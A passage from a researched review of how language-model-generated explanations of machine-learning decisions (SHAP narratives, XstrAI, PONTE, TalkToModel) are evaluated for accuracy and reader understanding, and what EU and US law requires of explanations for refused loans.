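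Whether this is a misreport depends on how the text presents the order. Suppose the letter to the loan applicant began with the repayments because the applicant could reduce them by borrowing less. "The most important reason was the size of your repayments" would be false, since SHAP ranked them last. "Of the things you may be able to change, the repayments counted slightly against you and the loan length counted most" would be true and more useful than a bare ranking. If a text doesn't explain the order, many readers will probably assume the first feature listed is the most important.

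The rank score cannot reliably distinguish these cases. When a text had no words such as "first" or "most important", one of the study's two extraction methods inferred the ranks from the order of mention, so a clearly labelled list of changeable features would lose points just as a misleading one would.

The reordering also conflicts with another of XstrAI's rules, under which the Reviewer rejects lifestyle advice. A patient who reads about their weight first may take that as advice. As with loan length, the SHAP value for body mass index doesn't show how changing it would affect the prediction, so the system would need to rerun the model with a different value to justify putting it first.

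### How judges and readers rated the texts

Three judge models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, matched all of XstrAI's texts to their intended audiences. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time. This confirms that the three versions differ clearly, but it doesn't show that they suit their readers.

When the judges ranked all 14 texts, XstrAI's version came first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind the two single-prompt texts written for that audience. The researchers converted the rankings into scores, where 0 is the score of the average system and a 1-point lead means winning about 73% of direct comparisons. XstrAI's patient text scored 6.27 when the judges ranked for patients and −4.88 when they ranked for data scientists. Generic texts scored near the average for every audience.

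In the patient ranking, the judges' preferences depended little on accuracy. They preferred XstrAI's text to the Qwen single-prompt text in about 84% of direct comparisons, although the Qwen text gave the right direction far more often.

XstrAI's lead over the runner-up was largest on the clinician texts, where it won about 85% of comparisons, but the judges also agreed least on these texts. Musicco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the variety of acceptable clinical styles. The judges may also disagree because they don't know what clinicians want. Having clinicians rank the same texts would help decide between these explanations.

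Fifteen people did read XstrAI's texts: five medical specialists, five data scientists and five lay people, who took the place of patients. Each read six texts written for their own group and rated statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to read" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were as follows:

| Quality | Clinicians | Data scientists | Lay readers |
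|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 4.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 |
| Clarity | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Usefulness | 4.3 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Increased trust | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Too much effort (lower is better) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Each group read only the version written for it, and nobody read a text from another system, so the ratings can't show whether adapting the texts helped. Clinicians might have liked the patient version just as much. The readers also rated their own understanding and weren't tested on whether they knew which features had raised the estimate. With five people in each group, the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

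### PONTE: style settings that respond to the reader

XstrAI writes for three types of reader, whereas *PONTE* describes a system that adapts to an individual. It has four style settings, each from 0 to 1:

- Technicality controls how much technical language and data the text contains.
- Verbosity ranges from clipped statements to continuous prose.
- Depth ranges from separate remarks about each feature to an account of how several features work together.
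- Actionability ranges from describing the decision to giving steps towards a different one.

The system starts from typical settings for a role, such as patient or clinician. The reader then comments on the text in ordinary language, and a language model translates the comment into a change Δ between −1 and 1 for each setting. The new settings *s* are:

$$s_{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(s_t + 0.2\,\Delta_t)$$

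"Clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. Suppose technicality is set to 0.6 and an applicant complains that the explanation has too many figures. If the language model translates this complaint as −1, the setting falls to 0.4 and the system writes a new explanation. Each comment can change a setting by at most 0.2, so one misunderstood comment can't transform the explanation. When the reader is satisfied, the system saves the settings for next time.

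Each text must pass several checks before the reader sees it. A program finds the numbers by their tags and compares them with the explainer's output, allowing a difference of 0.05. It also checks that the text names every feature that would have to change for a different outcome. Another language model scores the style against the four settings. If a check fails, the system revises the text, up to ten times.

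These checks can miss errors. In the loan case, a tolerance of 0.05 in the SHAP values would allow a text to pass even if it doubled the effect of the repayments from 0.05 to 0.10. More importantly, the number check cannot catch a false sentence that contains no number, such as "your credit history counted against you". Texts with low technicality will contain more sentences without numbers, so the check is weakest for lay readers, who are least able to notice an error themselves. Despite this, *PONTE* describes correctness as guaranteed by the system's design and leaves it out of the human studies.

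The system retrieves passages from a chosen collection, such as peer-reviewed medical papers or financial regulations, to supply reasons that go beyond the explainer's output. This can prevent false claims about medicine or lending, but a paper on diabetes isn't evidence that the model used a feature for the reason given in the paper. The researchers assessed the retrieval step only indirectly, by asking people whether the texts were clear and logical.

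In automatic tests on diabetes and loan data, the checks mostly improved completeness and style. They raised the share of texts that named all the required features from 80%–95% to 97%–99%. In the worst case, the share that matched the intended style rose from 39% to 94%. The share with correct numbers rose from 96%–99% to 100%. Because the system keeps revising until a text passes, these figures mainly show that revision works by the system's own standards.

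In one of the two small studies that involved people, three participants played assigned roles and gave feedback to make the settings match those of the role. They succeeded in 75% of attempts on the diabetes data and in all attempts on the loan data. Successful attempts took about two rounds on average.

In the other, 17 people played a patient, a clinician, a loan applicant and a bank officer in turn. They rated each of the four style qualities as low, medium or high, and the researchers compared these ratings with the settings used to generate the text. Agreement was 0.86 for technicality, 0.78 for verbosity, 0.73 for actionability and 0.69 for depth, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing would score 0.50 when the correct answer is low or high and 0.67 when it is medium, so the result for depth is weak.

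Most participants found the texts clear and satisfactory, but nine of the 17 had a background in computer science. The four from economics or finance were less positive, especially about whether the texts helped them see what would have to change. Four people are too few to support a conclusion, but they were probably the best qualified to judge advice about loans. Computer scientists playing patients also differ from real patients, because they already know what a model is and have no diagnosis to worry about.

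### Does expertise change what readers need?

Stronger evidence comes from studies that give the same explanations to people with different levels of expertise. Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert did this in *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021). Lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but understood them significantly less well. They understood a hybrid of the two better than the visual version, and it was no harder to use. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2023), by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, cites the 2021 study as evidence that lay users can prefer complex explanations even when they misinterpret them.

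*How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon made explanations harder to understand but sometimes more satisfying, because readers assumed that it filled gaps. An applicant might therefore be happier with a letter that mentions "SHAP attributions" but learn less from it. This is a problem for any system that, like *PONTE*, adjusts its texts until the reader is satisfied.

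Experts may be harder to satisfy than novices. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (*Explaining AI Without Code*, 2026) added three kinds of explanatory chart, including SHAP, to software that lets people build models without programming, and tested them with ten machine-learning novices and ten experts. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but the paper does not give separate success rates for the two groups. Novices rated the explanations more highly and trusted the system more readily, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking in detail. The overall difference in satisfaction was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), though a study of only 20 people could have missed a real difference. The study also tested charts rather than written explanations.

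Knowledge of the subject and knowledge of machine learning may also have different effects. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, finds that experts usually gain more from explanations than novices do. In one experiment it describes, people judged predictions about reoffending, which they knew something about, and about forest types, which they did not. How well different explanations worked depended heavily on this knowledge. A credit analyst may therefore benefit from an explanation that wouldn't help an applicant, even if neither knows how SHAP works.

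The evidence on technical expertise is mixed. *Whom do Explanations Serve* (2024), a survey of studies on systems that recommend products or media, found only four that tested whether technical expertise changed an explanation's effect. Some found that expertise changed how effective, efficient or persuasive the explanation was, and others did not.

There is less support for adapting explanations to finer differences between people. Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, asked 149 people to review online comments that a model had classified as toxic or not, with LIME highlighting the words that mattered most. They also recorded each person's age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits. Only age and the trait openness were related to how well people actually understood the explanations. Nimmo and colleagues conclude that personalisation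 based on such details may not be worth pursuing. But the task required no special knowledge, so the study is weak evidence about whether doctors and patients need different explanations.

Lay readers differ in how much they want to read. Szymanski, Conati and colleagues tested explanations in an app for people with chronic pain. The app recommended exercises and explained each recommendation with a text, a chart of the most important factors, or both. Most of the 262 participants preferred the combination, but people who enjoy activities that require thinking (a high "need for cognition") rated the single formats more positively than the combination.

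Two reports with the same number of participants differ on how much combining formats helped. The 2023 paper found an improvement only in perceived usefulness. The journal article, *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), reports significant improvements in trust, transparency, persuasiveness, usefulness and satisfaction. In the 2023 study, every participant saw a single format first and the combination second, so some of the improvement could have come from participants getting used to the app. The questionnaires measured opinions and did not test understanding.

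These studies support separate explanations for broad groups, such as analysts and applicants, more than explanations tailored to detailed personal profiles. They also suggest that designers should test lay readers' understanding instead of relying on those readers' preferences.

### One text, separate texts or detail on request

A lender could write one text for everyone, a separate text for each audience, or a short text with further detail on request.

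A single text is the easiest to check, and it lets the applicant and the loan officer discuss the same document. But it has to suit both the least expert reader and the analyst, who needs scores that many applicants won't understand. A single text works best when the model uses few features and the facts are familiar, as in the loan case.

Separate texts avoid this compromise, and a language model can produce them with little extra work. Paraschou and colleagues' method, for example, returns an expert's list and a lay paragraph in one response. But the lender has to check every version, since XstrAI's patient texts lost many of the signs, although its clinician texts kept them all. If the two versions conflict, the reader of the simpler one is unlikely to find out. Someone also has to decide which version each reader gets. A patient may be a nurse, and an applicant may show the letter to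 a debt adviser who needs the figures.

The third design, progressive disclosure, starts with a short explanation and reveals more when the reader asks. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) bases its proposal on studies of a program that estimated how positive a piece of writing was. One version showed only the overall rating, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before using the program, the 100 participants in the first study expected the more detailed version to be more accurate. After trying both, they were evenly split over which they preferred, and some found the colours distracting.

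A second study, with 12 people, showed how correct details can mislead. The program treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which fits research linking frequent use of "I" to low mood, but participants thought it was a mistake. Some also assumed that the rating was the ratio of positive to negative words, so they were confused when one strongly negative word outweighed several mildly positive ones. One participant had seen every coloured word and still wanted "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

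Springer and Whittaker therefore suggested revealing the explanation in steps. The program would first show the rating alone, then a sentence on how it calculated the rating, then the few most influential words, and finally the remaining words and details of the data and model. For medical predictions, they proposed ending with a tool that lets users change a patient's details and see how the estimate responds. Applied to the loan refusal, the steps might be:

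1. The decision and the main reasons, with their directions and the applicant's own figures: a 48-month loan and a balance of 150 euros.
2. All four features, along with the estimate, the average and the limit.
3. The SHAP values, with an explanation of what they are relative to.
4. A tool that runs the model again with a different loan length or amount.

The applicant could stop after the first step, and the analyst could go straight to the third. Both would use the same record, so the adviser could see the figures behind the applicant's letter. A dialogue system would also let readers ask questions in their own words.

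*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* cites a study suggesting that people understand a model more accurately if they see a higher-level explanation before details of individual cases. However, Abarca and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between people who worked through three explanations one at a time and people who received them together. Springer and Whittaker did not test their full design. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) proposes a similar design, which gives a plain summary first and ranked features on request, but leaves testing to future work.

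*Less or More* (2025) compared ways of presenting a language model's reasons on very small screens. People acted faster with short, structured explanations than with full text, and reported better understanding with either format than with no explanation. But they were less satisfied when the device showed the short version only some of the time than when it always showed the full text.

The main risk of giving details only on request is that people won't ask for them. The D^3 Institute at Harvard describes an experiment in which participants assessed a loan that an AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in employment. They stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason, and then received private information about why the gap had occurred. The researchers concluded that people ask for too few explanations because they don't foresee how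 useful an explanation becomes when combined with their own knowledge.

A rejected loan applicant may know that the lender has the wrong balance or has missed a savings account, but they won't think of this unless they learn that the balance mattered. The explanation must therefore start with the main features, the values the lender used and whether each one raised or lowered the chance of approval. SHAP values can come later, because applicants can spot a wrong balance without them.

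## What does the law require an explanation to say?

A lender that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to explain the decision. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. In the United States, a lender must state its reasons for refusing credit, whether or not it used a model. None of these rules mentions attribution scores or generated narratives, so lenders have to work out which kinds of text comply.

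### The GDPR's right to "meaningful information"

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them, and to information about its significance and expected consequences. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and to use clear and plain language.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or because the person has consented, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

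A lender can't avoid these duties simply by buying its scores from another company. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under the ruling, a score counts as an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The rule may not apply if a loan officer treats the score as one piece of evidence among several.

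### A refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, is the leading judgment on what "meaningful information" includes. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK not creditworthy.

The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had given CK a score and stated that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found in 2019 that this was not enough. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce that decision, considered that the agency had met its duty, so CK went to court again.

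The information also appeared to be false. It showed CK as having very good credit, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that the agency should disclose at least four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

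To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same formula in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

### Formulas, counterfactuals and trade secrets

The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. Complex calculations do not exempt a company from this duty.

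The CJEU based this on the right's purpose of letting people contest decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons. It suggested that it could be enough to tell CK to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. However, the CJEU left it to the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in CK's case.

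Under the judgment, people can check the accuracy of their input data through the general right of access in Article 15, not through the right to an explanation. A lender might therefore be able to leave the 150-euro balance out of its explanation, but would have to disclose it to an applicant who asked for their data. The judgment also requires the agency to explain any difference between the result it gave CK and the result of the actual assessment.

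Trade secrecy does not justify a blanket refusal. A company that considers some of the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow a law like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In the invented loan case, a court could use this procedure to compare the lender's letter with the attribution table, even if the applicant never saw the table.

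The GDPR may change. Proposed amendments were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 86* page gives the current text of the AI Act's right to an explanation. This right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, names credit scoring as one of these systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements.

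Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan officer who consulted the model before refusing. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. An applicant refused automatically by a program would rely on the GDPR instead. An article from the research programme AlgoSoc therefore argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the consumer organisation BEUC, insists that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The CJEU applies that test under the GDPR, but the wording of Article 86 does not include it.

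It is less clear when people can start using the right. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but not Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the remaining provisions kept the original date. On its wording, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

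Two other provisions could make the right ineffective for now. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is among those postponed, so a lender could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that already exists. The amended Article 111 is harder to overcome. It exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, so a credit model from 2026 might remain exempt even after December 2027. How these provisions fit together is unsettled, so the GDPR offers a safer claim to applicants who can use it.

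### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. According to the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, applicants were to learn, for example, that they had recently changed jobs or already had too much debt, rather than only that they had not met a lender's standards.

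Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot merely state that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. "Our model estimated your risk of default at 60%, above our limit of 50%" would therefore not be enough.

The official interpretation, published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds three points:

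- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence", for example, without stating that the residence was too short.

Regulation B provides sample forms with a checklist of common reasons. Under its Appendix C, ticking the closest item does not satisfy the rule if the lender used a different factor.

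The interpretation allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. These comparisons can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

### What happened to the guidance on complex algorithms

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to opaque models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). Circular 2023-03 concluded that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate (CFPB, 2023).

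The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of documents on other subjects (*Withdrawn Guidance*). In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said that it wanted to issue only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back enforcement. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" but said it would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

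The withdrawal did not change the legal duty, which comes from the Act and Regulation B. Lenders using opaque models must still give specific and accurate reasons, although the agency has stopped explaining this requirement and does less to enforce it. Other federal agencies and the states share some of the enforcement. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

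A trade-press article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a new circular with much the same message on 5 May 2026. This is unconfirmed, and the description is so close to Circular 2022-03 that the article may actually be about that earlier circular.

Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* does not list the duty to give reasons among the changes. The amendment removed the "effects test", under which a practice could be discriminatory because of its results alone. That test might have helped applicants challenge narratives that are less accurate for one social group than for another.

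### The loan refusal under each standard

Suppose the lender in the invented case has three possible explanations. One is the SHAP table. Another is the narrative about the 48-month loan and the 150-euro balance. The third is a counterfactual, for which the lender reran the model with a 36-month loan and found that the estimate fell to 0.45, below the limit. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not concern texts like these, so the following table gives only the likely results:

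| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP table | Probably too hard to understand | Does not state the model's role | Contains the reasons but doesn't single out the main ones |
| Narrative | Probably enough, if accurate | Enough if it states the model's role | Enough if it names the right factors |
| Counterfactual | Possibly enough | Does not state the model's role | Probably not enough |

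The SHAP table has only four rows, so it is much simpler than the formulas the CJEU had in mind. But an applicant who doesn't know what +0.20 is measured against can't use the table to contest the decision. In the American notice, the lender would also have to leave out the credit history, because it lowered the estimate and so was not a reason for the refusal.

The narrative is easier to understand but can go wrong in more ways. If it presented the clean credit history as a reason for the refusal, it would fail under both the GDPR and Regulation B. Its remark that a lot can change in 48 months is also a legal risk, because nothing shows that the model applied that principle. American lenders don't have to explain why a factor counted, so they gain nothing by adding such remarks.

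The counterfactual shows how the European and American standards differ. From it, the applicant learns that a shorter loan would have changed the result, which may satisfy the CJEU. But it may not satisfy Regulation B, because it omits the account balance, which was probably also a principal reason. A notice that read only "length of loan, account balance" might satisfy Regulation B, but a European applicant would not learn from it how the lender had used those facts.

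One short letter could meet all three standards:

> Our computer model estimated your risk of default at 60%. We automatically refuse applications with an estimate above 50%, and no member of staff reviewed yours. The main reasons were the length of the loan (48 months) and the low balance in your account (150 euros). If you had applied for a 36-month loan and nothing else had changed, the estimate would have been 45% and we would have approved your application.

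A language model could not write this letter from the SHAP table alone. The lender would have to supply the limit and the fact that nobody reviewed the application, and run its own model again to get the information for the last sentence.

### How accurate, and how easy to understand?

The GDPR requires an explanation to be intelligible and to describe accurately the procedure "actually applied". Article 86 requires an explanation to be clear and "meaningful". It does not mention accuracy, but a false explanation could hardly be meaningful. Regulation B requires accuracy, but its rules on reasons require little that would help an applicant understand the model.

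Where the rules require accuracy, an explanation must describe the decision accurately. A lender that copied every SHAP value correctly could still break the rules if those values misdescribed the model. For example, conditional SHAP values can assign credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so an American notice based on them could name a factor that the lender never scored.

Most disagreements between explainers have no such clear legal answer. If one explainer ranks loan length first and another ranks account balance first, the rules do not determine which ranking a European lender should use, and the American interpretation accepts more than one comparison. The CJEU also did not address whether a post-hoc approximation can count as describing the procedure actually applied, or how close it would have to be.

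The judgment also does not specify which counterfactual change a company should describe, or whether it must be the smallest one that would alter the result.

Applicants also have limited means of checking the explanations they receive. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be extensive enough for CK to verify it, and the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. An applicant may need a data protection authority or a court to compare the explanation with the model. The rules do not require a company to test whether applicants understand its explanations.

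## Do readers understand the model better?

A company that wants to know whether people understand its explanations can ask them or test them. The results can differ, since an applicant may feel that a letter made everything clear and still be wrong about whether their credit history helped them. Testing is less common than asking. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, cite a finding that only 22% of tools for explaining AI come with a user study that measures comprehension.

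### Four ways to measure understanding

Readers use rating scales to judge their own understanding. Kaufman and colleagues, for example, asked, "How well did you understand the way this model makes decisions?" Such questions are easy to ask and work with any kind of explanation. But the answer depends on how much the reader thinks there is to understand. An applicant who imagines the model follows two or three simple rules may feel they know it completely after reading about two features.

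Readability formulas don't involve readers at all. The widely used Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade that a text requires:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formula can flag long sentences and long words, but it does not measure meaning. "Your clean record helped you", "Your clean record hurt you" and "The SHAP value was high" each have five words and six syllables, so all three get a grade of 0.5, below first grade. The first two contradict each other, and most applicants would not understand the third.

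Comprehension questions have right and wrong answers. Kaufman and colleagues asked readers whether a model would approve a loan, which feature mattered most, and which features pushed the decision towards yes or no. Readers can often find the answers in the explanation itself, so a high score may show only that they can read it.

Questions about what an explanation omits are harder. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that when people found explanations especially easy to understand, they grasped what was stated but did poorly on questions about what was left unspecified. In the invented loan refusal, one such question is whether the lender would have approved a 36-month loan. The SHAP table doesn't answer this, so a test that accepts only "yes" or "no" would fail to identify readers who wrongly think it does.

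Prediction tasks measure simulatability by having readers apply what they learned to a new case. A low score is hard to interpret because someone may understand the main reasons for one decision and still be unable to predict how a complicated model will treat a different person.

### Higher ratings for charts with text

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) studied whether adding a written explanation to an explanatory chart helps readers. They took seven charts and images from published work, including SHAP and LIME charts, on subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a text for each. In August 2026, 128 people recruited online went through all seven scenarios once with the texts and once without, in random order.

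After each scenario, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction. With the texts, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35, and the average for trust rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 before rounding. The understanding rating rose in every scenario, by between 0.19 and 0.53 points. An earlier test with 63 other people and texts by GPT-4o gave similar gains of 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

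People who seldom used XAI tools gained the most on both ratings. They may have had more to learn, but frequent users also gave higher ratings overall, which left them less room to improve on a five-point scale. The measure of experience is doubtful, because 59% of participants said they used XAI tools at least weekly, which is surprisingly high for a general online sample. Some may have counted ordinary chatbots.

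The study cannot show that understanding rose, because participants did not have to answer any questions about the models. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding. The example text in the paper is almost 200 words long, yet participants spent only about 5% longer on the pages with text, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many people may have skimmed the texts or spent less time on the charts.

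The texts also gave reasons for trust unrelated to reading the chart. The prompt required GPT-5.6 Sol to present the chart as support for human decisions and to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text on circuit boards ended by reporting that such images had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding and one of the two largest gains in trust.

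The researchers did not compare good models with bad ones, or correct predictions with incorrect ones, so the study does not show whether the extra trust was deserved. A statistical analysis attributed 0.24 points of the gain in trust to the gain in perceived understanding. But the same people rated both their trust and their understanding, and a confident text could have raised both ratings without teaching them anything.

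### When better understanding lowers trust

Kaufman and colleagues measured perceived and tested understanding in the same people. In 11 surveys, they showed charts explaining a model's loan decisions to 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. In the first six surveys, with 438 people, the model was biased in favour of men, and each survey used a different kind of chart.

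People's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of 0.33 with their test scores, so the ratings accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in scores. People who scored higher tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to the bias, which people were more likely to notice if they understood the model.

Three experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers added exact values to a chart where readers previously had to estimate each feature's effect. Comprehension rose by 0.68 standard deviations, and trust fell by 0.26. In the second, they replaced the biased model with a fairer one, and trust rose by 0.44. In the third, they kept the biased model and compared two chart designs. Trust was about 0.2 higher with the design that made the bias less obvious.

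Trust can rise because the model is better or because the explanation hides a fault, and readers can't tell which from the ratings in Truss and colleagues' study. People also trusted the loan model more when they thought it would have given them a loan, so a rejected applicant's low rating may reflect disappointment with the decision more than a badly written letter.

The test scores have a weakness too, because they partly depend on how well each chart suited the questions. Charts that print the size and direction of each effect did best, partly because the questions were about exactly those facts. One of the lowest-scoring charts shows how the estimate would change if a single feature changed. It isn't designed to rank features, but participants had to name the most important one.

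### How TalkToModel answers a question

A reader who doesn't understand an explanation usually can't ask it anything. TalkToModel lets people put questions about a model in ordinary language. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe how it answers them:

1. A language model translates the question into a command. For example, a question about the three most important features for people older than 35 becomes "filter age greater than 35 and topk 3".
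2. A program runs the command on the data and the model. The available operations include selecting a group, changing a feature, ranking features, finding counterfactuals and listing common errors.
3. The program puts the result into a template.

Some commands refer back to earlier questions, so a user can follow up with "What if they were twenty years older?" In the loan case, an applicant could ask about a 36-month loan, and TalkToModel would rerun the lender's model with the new length.

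When a user asks for the reasons behind a prediction, TalkToModel tries SHAP and four versions of LIME. It slightly alters the features that each method ranks highest and chooses the method for which this changes the prediction most.

Because templates produce the answers, the language model cannot invent a number, but it can turn a question into the wrong command, even though the program restricts it to valid ones. In a test with reworded questions, the best version produced the right command for 64% to 77% of them, depending on the dataset. When the right command combined operations in a way absent from the training examples, the figure was only 24% to 51%. When the command is wrong, the user gets a correct answer to a question they didn't ask, and may not notice. These tests used T5, a small language model by current standards, so a newer one would probably make fewer mistakes.

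### Health workers and machine-learning practitioners

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a dashboard of interactive charts that offered similar information. The participants were 45 health workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level knowledge of it. Each used TalkToModel to answer five multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model and the dashboard to answer five similar ones. They could also choose "could not determine".

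| Result | Health workers: TalkToModel | Health workers: dashboard | Practitioners: TalkToModel | Practitioners: dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 86.2% | 74.7% | 93.9% | 73.8% |
| Correct, of those answered | 91.8% | 66.1% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Correct, of all questions | 79% | 49% | 94% | 46% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Participants were also faster with TalkToModel, with a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159.

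These are large differences in how well people found information, which is not the same as understanding the model. For one question, participants had to give the predicted probability of diabetes if a certain patient's body mass index fell by five. They could type the question into TalkToModel and copy the answer, but in the dashboard they had to find the right page and settings. Almost half of the errors with the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for one patient, which took several steps to answer. Nobody had to answer questions afterwards without the tools, so the study doesn't show what people learned about the model.

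Quick and accurate answers may be what matters for a doctor who will always have the tool available. But the doctor has to know what to ask, whereas the study supplied the questions.

The practitioners did better with TalkToModel, answering every question they attempted correctly, but while working they reported similar confidence in their answers and similar trust with both tools. Only 53.8% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 73.3% of health workers. One practitioner preferred to examine the data and reach their own conclusion rather than get an answer within seconds.

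### Choosing a classifier after a conversation

*Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could use explanations better after discussing them. The 60 participants came from fields such as business, psychology and biology, and had never been involved in explainable AI research. Each saw explanations of image classifiers from one of four methods (LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients), which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the classification.

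Zhang and colleagues asked participants to choose which of three classifiers would do best on new images. The classifiers were right on 84%, 72% and 57% of test images, but all three gave the same answer for the images shown, so participants could compare them only by their explanations. A prediction task would have been of little use here, because people can recognise what is in a photograph without an explanation.

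Participants made five choices before and five after one of three activities. One group discussed an explanation with EMCEE, a conversational agent that the researchers had trained for the purpose. Another did so with LLaVA-1.5, the general model on which EMCEE is based. The third studied the explanation alone for 15 minutes. The table averages the published results over the four explainers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the ratings run from 1 to 7:

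| Group (20 people each) | Correct choices, before | Correct choices, after | Self-rated understanding, before | Self-rated understanding, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studied alone | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

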